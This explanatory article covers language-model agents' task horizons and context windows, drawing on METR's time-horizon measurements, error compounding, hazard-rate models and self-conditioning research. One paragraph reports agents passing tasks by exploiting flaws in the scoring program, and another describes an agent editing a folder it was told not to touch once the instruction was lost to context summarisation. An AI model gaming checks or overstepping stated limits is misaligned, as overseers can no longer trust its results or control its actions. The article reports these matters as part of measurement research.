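# Long tasks and long video: how far context windows can carry language-model agents

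## What are a task horizon and a context window?

A language-model agent is a large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, that works in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Developers use agents to write and repair software, and for research and office work. Two quantities limit how much an agent can take on. Its time horizon, or task horizon, is the length of task at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by the time a skilled person would need. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours finishes about half of the tasks that would take such a person four hours. Its context window is the largest number of tokens (short pieces of text, or small parts of an image) that the model can process at once. Researchers measure the horizon by testing the agent, while the window is a design limit that the developer publishes.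 People easily confuse the two because long tasks tend to produce a lot of text.

### One job, step by step

Anthropic describes a small repair in a guide for programmers who build on its coding agent, Claude Code. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of program code. Before the model produces any output, its context already holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a description of every tool the model may use, and the user's sentence. The model first requests a run of the project's tests. Software around the model runs them and adds the result, three failures, to the context. The model then requests the code file and its test file, and the software adds the contents of both. Next, the model writes a change to auth.ts and requests the tests again, and all three pass. It then tells the user that the tests pass, and the loop ends because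 this output contains no tool request.

A language model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, opens files, runs commands and decides what enters the context. The harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also adds to the context the rules on which folders the agent may write to, the folder it is working in and any standing instructions from the user (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

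During a job like this one, nothing leaves the context. Each pass through the loop is a new call to the model, and each call includes the full history. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same arrangement for GitHub's agent. By the last pass of the bug fix, the context still contains three messages about errors that no longer exist, and the old text of auth.ts alongside the edit that replaced part of it. The model has to infer the file's current state from the order of events, whereas a programmer would see only the current version on screen. Three error messages and two files are not much to sort through, but one large file or one command with long output can add thousands of tokens in a single pass, and a bigger job chains dozens of tool calls, or hundreds in Bolin's account.

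The model's weights, the numbers set during training that hold its general knowledge, stay the same from the first pass to the last. The agent's information about this particular bug comes from the text in its context. Developers change the weights beforehand, and for agents they often use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a check such as running the tests scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the moves in high-scoring attempts more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

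### Tokens, attention and the KV cache

A token can be a single character or a whole word, and long words take several tokens. The model represents each token as an integer that indexes an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters per token, or 60 to 80 English words per 100 tokens.

The largest context windows now hold about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation page lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a directory entry for the successor released on 17 November 2026, gives the same figures. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists one million, with up to 128,000 of output, and LLM Reference's *Claude Fable Models by Anthropic* also lists one million for Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Google's *Long context* guide gives "1 million or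 more" for many Gemini models. AI Toolbox lists 1,048,576 tokens, shared between input and output, for the Gemini 4 models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* equates that window to about 1,500 A4 pages.

These are the limits for programmers who call the models directly. People who use an app or a subscription plan can get lower limits. Google's Gemini app gives users without a paid plan 32,000 tokens, according to AI Toolbox, and Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 tokens for several slightly older models.

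Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reported the same million-token window for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much older Google model. It also noted that Google had built a version of the still older Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window but had not released it because of its cost. Most of the cost comes from how the model uses what is in the window.

The leading language models are transformers, a design whose central operation is attention. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It compares each new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, and the better a key matches, the more that earlier token's value contributes to the processing of the new one. In the bug fix, attention lets the model use a function's name in an error message when it processes a line of code several thousand tokens later. Because the model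 compares each token with all earlier ones, a plain transformer reading *n* tokens makes about *n*²/2 comparisons in each attention layer. Ten times as much text therefore requires about a hundred times as many comparisons, from five billion for 100,000 tokens to 500 billion for a million.

A token's key and value do not change once the model has computed them, because each token draws only on what came before it. The system therefore stores them in memory, in the KV cache, and for each new token computes only that token's own numbers before comparing it with earlier tokens. This saves a great deal of computation, but the cache takes up more memory with every token in the context.

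Agents depend on this saving more than chatbots do, because an agent resends everything on every pass. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and adds 2,000 on each pass. Its fiftieth call contains 108,000 tokens, about a tenth of a large window, but the fifty calls together send 2.95 million. If the provider keeps the cache between calls, the model has to process only 108,000 of those, because the rest are repeats. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 for a million tokens of fresh input and $0.20 for a million read from the cache. At those prices, the fifty calls would cost $23.60 without caching and about $1.43 with it, excluding the model's output and any fee for writing to the cache.

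The reuse works only if the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. Bolin describes a bug in Codex that broke the match by listing the agent's tools in a varying order. A harness also breaks the match when it edits the early part of a context.

### Four measures of length

"Long" can mean at least four things when people speak of long tasks.

Researchers usually measure task horizons in human working time. This measure does not depend on the model, so they can compare systems from different years on one scale. Its weakness is that people and models are slow at different things.

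The number of dependent steps is the length of the longest chain of actions in which each action builds on the one before. The bug fix took five tool calls, but its chain has four steps because the agent could read the two files in either order or at the same time. An error in one step carries into the steps that depend on it. If the agent misreads the first test result, the edit will be wrong too.

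Tokens measure the amount of material, and they can be counted in two ways. At the end of the fifty calls, the window held 108,000 tokens, but nearly three million had been sent along the way. The first count determines whether the job fits in the window, and the second has more to do with the bill.

Clock time is how long the user waits, and it depends as much on the hardware and the harness as on the task. iGeeksBlog's *GPT-6 Astra brings faster computer use and searchable context to ChatGPT* reports an OpenAI test in which GPT-6 Astra with a new harness completed a set of website tasks 1.9 times as fast as the company's previous set-up, though the tasks would have taken a person just as long as before. Clock time also matters to developers, since a training method that needs week-long rollouts takes weeks to try out.

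Three made-up jobs show how widely the measures can diverge. In the first, an agent gets nine novels, each the length of the first Harry Potter book, and must find the one in which a character loses a green umbrella. Epoch AI puts that book at about 75,000 words or 100,000 tokens, so nine just fit into GPT-6 Astra's input limit. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need 45 hours to read them all; the model can do the job in one call. In the second, the agent walks through a maze 300 moves long, giving a one-word command for each move and getting a short reply that names the open exits. In the third, it starts a set of tests that runs for six hours and then reads the one-line result.

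| Job | Human working time | Dependent steps | Tokens in the window | Clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella in nine novels | 45 hours | 1 | 900,000 | minutes |
| Maze of 300 moves | about 20 minutes | 300 | about 6,000 | about 10 minutes |
| Six-hour test run | a few minutes | 2 | a few hundred | 6 hours |

The novels would take a person by far the longest, but they require only one decision. The maze would fit into the smallest context window on the market, but the agent has 300 chances to go wrong in it. An agent said to have "worked for six hours" may have done nothing harder than the task in the third row. A horizon in human hours is therefore informative only when the kind of task is also stated. The tasks people care about mostly combine the first two rows, with a lot to read and many decisions to make.

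### Staying on course and keeping hold

How far an agent can go therefore depends on whether it can keep making sound decisions and correcting bad ones over a long task, and on whether it can retain what it has seen. The maze tests almost only the first ability, and the novels test almost only the second.

A larger context window does not by itself produce better decisions. Epoch AI points to Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock and trying to make a profit. Some models "derail" and lose large sums well before their windows are full, so lack of space cannot have been the cause. These models are old by now, and newer ones may last much longer. Epoch AI also describes users who abandon a long conversation and start afresh because the model gives too much weight to its own earlier mistakes, which are still in its context.

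Good judgment also can't recover information that is no longer in the agent's context window. Epoch AI estimates that a record of computer work at two screenshots a second, with 250 tokens for each, fills a million tokens in about 33 minutes. An agent that had watched a whole morning this way could make no mistakes at any step and still be unable to say what was on the screen at nine o'clock, unless something outside the window had stored it. Epoch AI also estimates that a person's reading and thinking, written out as text, comes to roughly 100,000 tokens a day. A million-token window therefore holds about ten working days of text but only about half an hour of screen recording.

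An agent can keep track of a long task without holding everything in its context window at once. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, reported for the Chinese site DoNews that Gemini 4 Argon helped Google's Chrome browser team restructure tens of millions of lines of code, and cut months of work to weeks. At ten tokens a line, even ten million lines come to a hundred million tokens, a hundred times the model's window. The work was possible because code is stored in named files, so an agent can search for the part it needs and read it again. A morning of screen recordings can't be searched this way unless somebody builds an index for it.

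In practice, each kind of failure can lead to the other. Suppose a user tells the agent at the start not to touch the payments folder. When a context is nearly full, Claude Code replaces its older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early on may not survive. An agent that has lost the instruction may well edit the folder, which looks to the user like poor judgment. Conversely, an agent that makes mistakes and backtracks fills its window with a record of both. It is often hard to tell from a failed run alone which problem came first. To find out, a tester has to vary the amount the agent reads while keeping the number of decisions fixed, or the reverse.

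## How long are the tasks that agents can now finish?

The leading agents can now finish technical tasks that would take a human expert about a working week. That estimate comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit whose chart of growing task lengths is often cited in debates about AI. Inside OpenAI, agents fail at more than half of the research tasks that take two to four hours. Both figures date from November 2026, and they may differ partly because of whose time METR measures and what it counts as success.

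### Timing people, then agents

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, put together 170 tasks for METR, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each marked by a program. The shortest take seconds, such as using the names of four files to tell which one is a script. A one-minute task is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. In a 56-minute task, the solver works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and writes a program to do it. One eight-hour task is to write code for graphics chips that makes a program for testing stock trades run 30 times as fast.

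Skilled professionals with about five years' experience made timed attempts at the longer tasks. They had the same tools as the agents and earned bonuses for finishing and for speed. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on the two sets of longer tasks succeeded. METR's researchers estimated the length of tasks for which they had no usable time.

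Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a logistic curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, *h*, is the task length at which *p* is 0.5. The 80% horizon is the length at which *p* is 0.8, which equals *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

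Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which puts β close to 1. An agent on that curve would finish 86% of ten-minute tasks, 20% of four-hour tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

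Among tasks about as long as a model's 50% horizon, the model may consistently complete some and consistently fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found something similar across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each run had succeeded independently with the fitted probability. Running a failed task again therefore helps less than that probability implies.

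The horizon also differs from the agent's running time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build piece by piece. An agent with a 40-hour horizon might need only an afternoon for a task that takes a person 40 hours.

The horizon also doesn't measure how much fits in a context window. Its formula doesn't include a token count, and in the 2025 tests METR's harness used simple history management to stay within each model's limit. The window mattered only in the extreme case of GPT-2, whose window was too small for the harness, so Kwa and colleagues gave it a zero on all but the shortest tasks.

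METR also excludes work that takes a long time only because there is a lot of it. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A search through ten million words isn't a long task either, because many readers could share it, so the search for a green umbrella in nine novels would not count as a 45-hour task. METR's example of a multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes new faults that only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

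### From an hour to a working week

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every 212 days (seven months) since 2019. Those numbers are now out of date. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* brought the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The first five rows below come from that release, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an account by METR researcher Cotra (2026).

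| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

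The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model failed few tasks in the suite, which left little evidence of the task length at which its success rate drops. Few tasks took people longer than 16 hours, and none took longer than 30. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January release and had estimated the times for the rest. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra had guessed in January that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and later concluded that this guess was too low, though without taking the 12-hour figure literally.

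Cheating adds to the uncertainty. An agent can sometimes pass a task without doing the work by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches the runs for this, and human reviewers decide how to re-score the suspicious ones. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the cheating. The suite has so few long tasks that re-scoring a handful of runs can change the estimate substantially.

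*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new round of measurements that METR published on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. According to The Information's summary, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

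At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the 2025 paper's seven-month rate. It is less clear that growth is still speeding up. Time Horizon 1.1 gave a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, and 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the two. The task suites differ, so small differences between these rates may mean nothing. The figures do rule out a return to the old pace, at least on this kind of task.

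A working week is also close to the task length at which the context window becomes a limit. At Epoch AI's daily token rate for a person's reading and thinking, a week's work would take up about half of a million-token window, and one more doubling of the horizon would fill it.

### How firm are the figures?

METR examined its own modelling choices in a research note in 2026, using Opus 4.6 as the main test case because its horizon lay nearest the edge of the suite. The note followed the discovery of a mistake in the fitting procedure, which had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to a fifth. (The first five rows of the table predate the correction.)

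Failures on very easy tasks can distort the estimated horizons. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on these tasks, but agents occasionally fail them, and those failures flatten the whole fitted curve. This lowers the 80% horizon and, for strong models, raises the 50% horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

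Other choices matter about as much. When METR dropped the tasks whose text and solutions are public, the model's horizon fell to just over 7 hours, almost entirely because this removed a few machine-learning tasks on which it had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Correcting for that noise might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. The largest uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite. It is often a factor of two in either direction, which alone would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere from 20 to 80 hours.

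By contrast, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-examined the human times and found that accounting for failed attempts raised METR's horizons by 28% to 47%. METR bases task lengths on successful attempts only, so if half the people who try a task give up, the average time of those who finish makes the task look easier than it was. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

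The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. This makes sense because an error that stretches all task lengths by the same factor shifts every model's horizon by that factor without changing the slope. The slope would change only if the error grew with task length. That could happen if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

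Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that difficulty for a model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Under that assumption, going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve, that all 26 models share. The curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, meaning that half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than two-minute tasks. The spline fits predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than the straight line on all twelve of their measures, and the gain was largest for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

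So models needed less improvement to climb through that range on METR's chart than to climb an equal distance higher up. The chart may still be right about overall progress. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted a plain ability score for each model, without converting it into minutes, the rescaled points were almost exactly where METR's had been.

Horizons beyond 30 hours are harder to predict, because difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line with task length. If the line flattens, a small gain in ability could extend the horizon from a week to a month, but if it steepens, the horizon could stall even as models improve.

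### Work that a program can't mark

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs. The instructions are complete, the solver needs no prior experience with the project, and a program can check the answer. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or a need to coordinate in real time. The tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points beyond what the task's length predicted. Success rates were lower on the messier half of the tasks but had risen at a similar pace.

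Familiarity with a project matters even more. METR had both its regular maintainers and outside contractors do a small set of real repairs to its own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents' success rates were in line with what the contractors' times would predict and lower than what the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. By the same ratios, work that takes a newcomer a working week would take someone who knows the code roughly two hours to a full day.

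Outside software, the time a task takes a human can be a poor predictor of whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak relationship between the two across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, and METR had the same problem with questions about video. METR expects time horizons for all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

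The November update tested models on some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both samples are narrow, and only METR's staff judged the first. Still, the lack of any useful designs is striking because the same generation of models can complete a week of checkable work. Developers also find judgment harder to train, since reinforcement learning works best when a program can score the attempt.

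*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard staff would expect of a colleague. The models had to gather the context and use the tools themselves. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. That figure is the share of a marking scheme that the work satisfied, not the share of tasks completed successfully. A report that meets two thirds of the requirements may still need an employee to redo it.

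Hong (2026) describes a later round with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which covers six models, including the top two on Epoch's index of general capability, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None reached the standard for an employee. Results had been worse in February, when Epoch's Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of a researcher's job to AI and it failed every task.

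### Inside OpenAI and Google

Developers can best see how agents perform on real work, and some began publishing figures in autumn 2026. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition describes what the system can do at its best and does not specify how often it completes such tasks.

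OpenAI followed in November with a second post about research acceleration, subtitled "The jagged frontier", which this time gave success rates. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model. Success evidently depends a lot on the kind of task, whatever its length. Lack of money is unlikely to have been the obstacle, since the company's top researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents.

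A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours would imply a 50% horizon of around two or three hours inside OpenAI, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds that the benchmark-based figure is 33 times the one observed inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google.

Naam bases the benchmark horizons on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from many benchmarks into one score per model, and the observed horizons on the companies' data on their own tasks. Neither is a METR measurement. Forecasters convert index scores into horizons by fitting a line through models that have both a score and a METR horizon, and using it to estimate horizons for models that METR has not measured. Naam's post also includes an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model available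 on 1 September, given as 133 times OpenAI's observed horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply observed horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare each company's data with an estimate for the same model. They imply benchmark horizons of six to seven hours.

That number is believable because METR's 80% horizons have been between a quarter and roughly a tenth of its 50% horizons, so a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should have an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours. If Naam's comparison is wrong, the error is more likely to be on the real-work side.

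One reply is that the two sets of tasks are timed by different kinds of worker. If OpenAI's 12 minutes is how long one of its own researchers would need for a task, an outside contractor might need one to three and a half hours, judging by METR's experience with its own software. That would reduce a ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7. The rest of the gap could be due to messiness, which lowers success rates even among tasks of the same length. If this is right, the charts are accurate for newcomers doing well-specified work, and Naam is right that such work is a small part of what researchers do.

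Some of the companies' tasks may also be impossible as stated, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. METR made sure that at least one person had completed each task in its original suite, but nobody does that for everyday requests. If 15% of those requests can't be done, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon will be very short however capable it is. The 50% horizon is affected much less. At that level, the gap between METR's figure and OpenAI's is perhaps 15-fold, about what the difference between contractors and maintainers could produce by itself.

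These replies work less well against Naam's second claim, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. A fixed handicap for context or messiness would lower the trend line without changing its slope, and Kwa and colleagues saw no difference in slope between their cleaner and messier tasks. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence against that. The tasks were probably changing as well, since OpenAI wrote in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. Once people find that an agent can handle easy requests, they start sending it harder ones of the same length, so the success rate at that length rises more slowly than the agent's ability.

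## Why does success fall as a task gets longer?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake and leave it uncorrected. Even a very low error rate compounds over hundreds of steps, and this alone produces a decline much like the one METR measured. Compounding is only a first approximation, because one mistake can make the next more likely and agents repair some of their mistakes. An agent also sometimes fails at a single step even though it handles all the others easily.

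### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has *T* steps and an agent gets each one wrong with probability *e*, however the other steps went. Suppose also that a single error ruins the result. The agent then succeeds with probability

*P* = (1 − *e*)ᵀ

An agent with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of getting through 69 steps without an error. For an even chance at 1,000 steps, it needs an error rate of about 0.07%, or one error in roughly 1,400 steps. To get through 1,000 steps 99% of the time, it needs an error rate of about one in 100,000.

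When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the number of steps an agent can manage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that this is easy to miss on short-question benchmarks. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step gains less than one percentage point there, but can complete tasks ten times as long. Time horizons can therefore keep doubling while gains in short-question accuracy become too small to notice.

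### A half-life for agents

METR's tasks have a length in human working time but no agreed number of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, carried the compounding law over to them by counting minutes instead. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, assumed that an agent's hazard rate stays constant. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Success then decays with task length in the way a radioactive substance decays with time:

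*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human and *h* is the agent's half-life, or 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to produce two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

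An agent with a half-life of 40 hours, about what METR now reports for the best models, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 13 hours, 90% on tasks of 6 hours and 99% on tasks of about 35 minutes. If the half-life doubles every 3.6 months, later agents would reach 80% on 40-hour tasks in about six months and 99% in almost two years.

Under this model, the 50% horizon should always be 3.1 times the 80% horizon, which can be tested against METR's published figures. In METR's first paper, the horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. In March 2026, METR put them at about 55 and 20 minutes on its original task suite, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). That ratio is 2.75, a little below Ord's prediction.

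The gap for Claude Opus 4.6 was much larger, at roughly ten times, but it fell to about four times when METR ignored the model's failures on very easy tasks. A constant hazard therefore describes the middle of the curve fairly well, but it poorly predicts how often a strong agent fails at simple tasks.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The reason was a new fit to METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to model the failure of machine parts:

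*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to the earlier one. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. The fitted *k* was around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. Better models had a lower hazard throughout, but *k* hardly changed over the years.

The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. The table applies three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The last is METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1, close to the slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

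| Curve | Task length at 99% success | Task length at 80% success | Success on 80-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 35 minutes | 13 hours | 25% |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 2 minutes | 6 hours | 35% |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 24 minutes | 10 hours | 33% |

The Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, yet they can give estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more for the 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can do with 99% reliability. Ord concludes that nobody knows what this horizon is, although a lot of useful work needs at least 99% reliability.

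These curves also don't directly show what happens during a task, because METR compares short tasks with different, longer ones. A mixture of tasks can make the hazard appear to fall when it doesn't. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half a constant 1% risk. The average hazard starts at 5.5% an hour. By the twentieth hour, most runs on the risky tasks have failed, so the surviving runs are mainly on the safer tasks and the average hazard is down to about 2.2%. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

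Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that success curves of this kind can't establish that the hazard falls during a task, however precise the measurements. Even a hazard that rises during every task could produce them. Repeated runs at the same task show how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. When Zhao used the repeated runs in METR's data, he found no reliable sign of a falling hazard, and for some of the stronger models the hazard seemed to rise.

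That result still depends on the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with a chain of small sums, in which each sum uses the answer to the one before. The 24-step version was identical to the first 24 steps of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 when another 24 followed. With gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open model, doubling the task from 48 steps to 96 lowered success on the first 48 by 31 percentage points.

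Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although on Qwen3-8B these added only 144 tokens. So a step's error rate depends partly on the size of the whole task. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right in short exercises may do worse on the same steps in the middle of a big job, so a calculation that applies the 99.9% rate to every step would overestimate its chance of finishing without an error. Both models are small, and neither was working as an agent, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a leading agent.

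### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The compounding law also assumes that an error does not change the chance of later errors. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required almost no planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

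Nearly all the models completed the first turn perfectly. But without writing out any reasoning, even the best Qwen3 or Gemma 3 model tested, which has 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth turn. That is an average error rate of about 4.5% a turn.

The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the earlier answers in the model's context to control the share that were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, which points to the length of the input as a cause, while models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were close to perfect. But as the share of wrong answers increased, accuracy fell for models of every size. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning.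 They suggest that it happens because a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a text full of errors with another error.

Self-conditioning can't explain why the models failed the task as a whole, because it begins only after a wrong addition has already made the total wrong. It matters when mistakes can be fixed, because an agent that has just made one is then less able to notice and fix it. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including simulated household chores and online shopping.

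Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did much better. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. It may also have helped that the harness deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each turn afresh. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models' written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Removing old turns from the context also helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their own work helped only partly.

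Reasoning also raised the number of additions a model could do in one go with 80% accuracy. None of the models tested got past six without it, but with it GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. By the compounding law, GPT-5's figure implies an error rate of about one in 10,000 additions. All of these models are more than a year old, and today's leading agents are reasoning models, so self-conditioning in its original form is probably a smaller problem than it was.

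### Is the decline steeper than compounding predicts?

If one error makes later errors more likely, success might fall faster than the compounding law predicts. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) claim in *Beyond pass@1* that it does fall faster. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. With a standard harness, average success was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes, 59.8% on those of up to half an hour, 50.5% on those of up to two hours and 52.1% on longer tasks.

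Khanal and colleagues base this claim on results from two models. They assume that tasks of up to half an hour have twice as many steps as the shortest tasks, and that tasks of up to two hours have four times as many. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks, so compounding would give a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, on the two-hour tasks, but its actual rate was 22.2%. Mistral Nemo succeeded on 53.5% of the shortest tasks, which would give 28.6% on the half-hour tasks, but its actual rate was only 12.1%.

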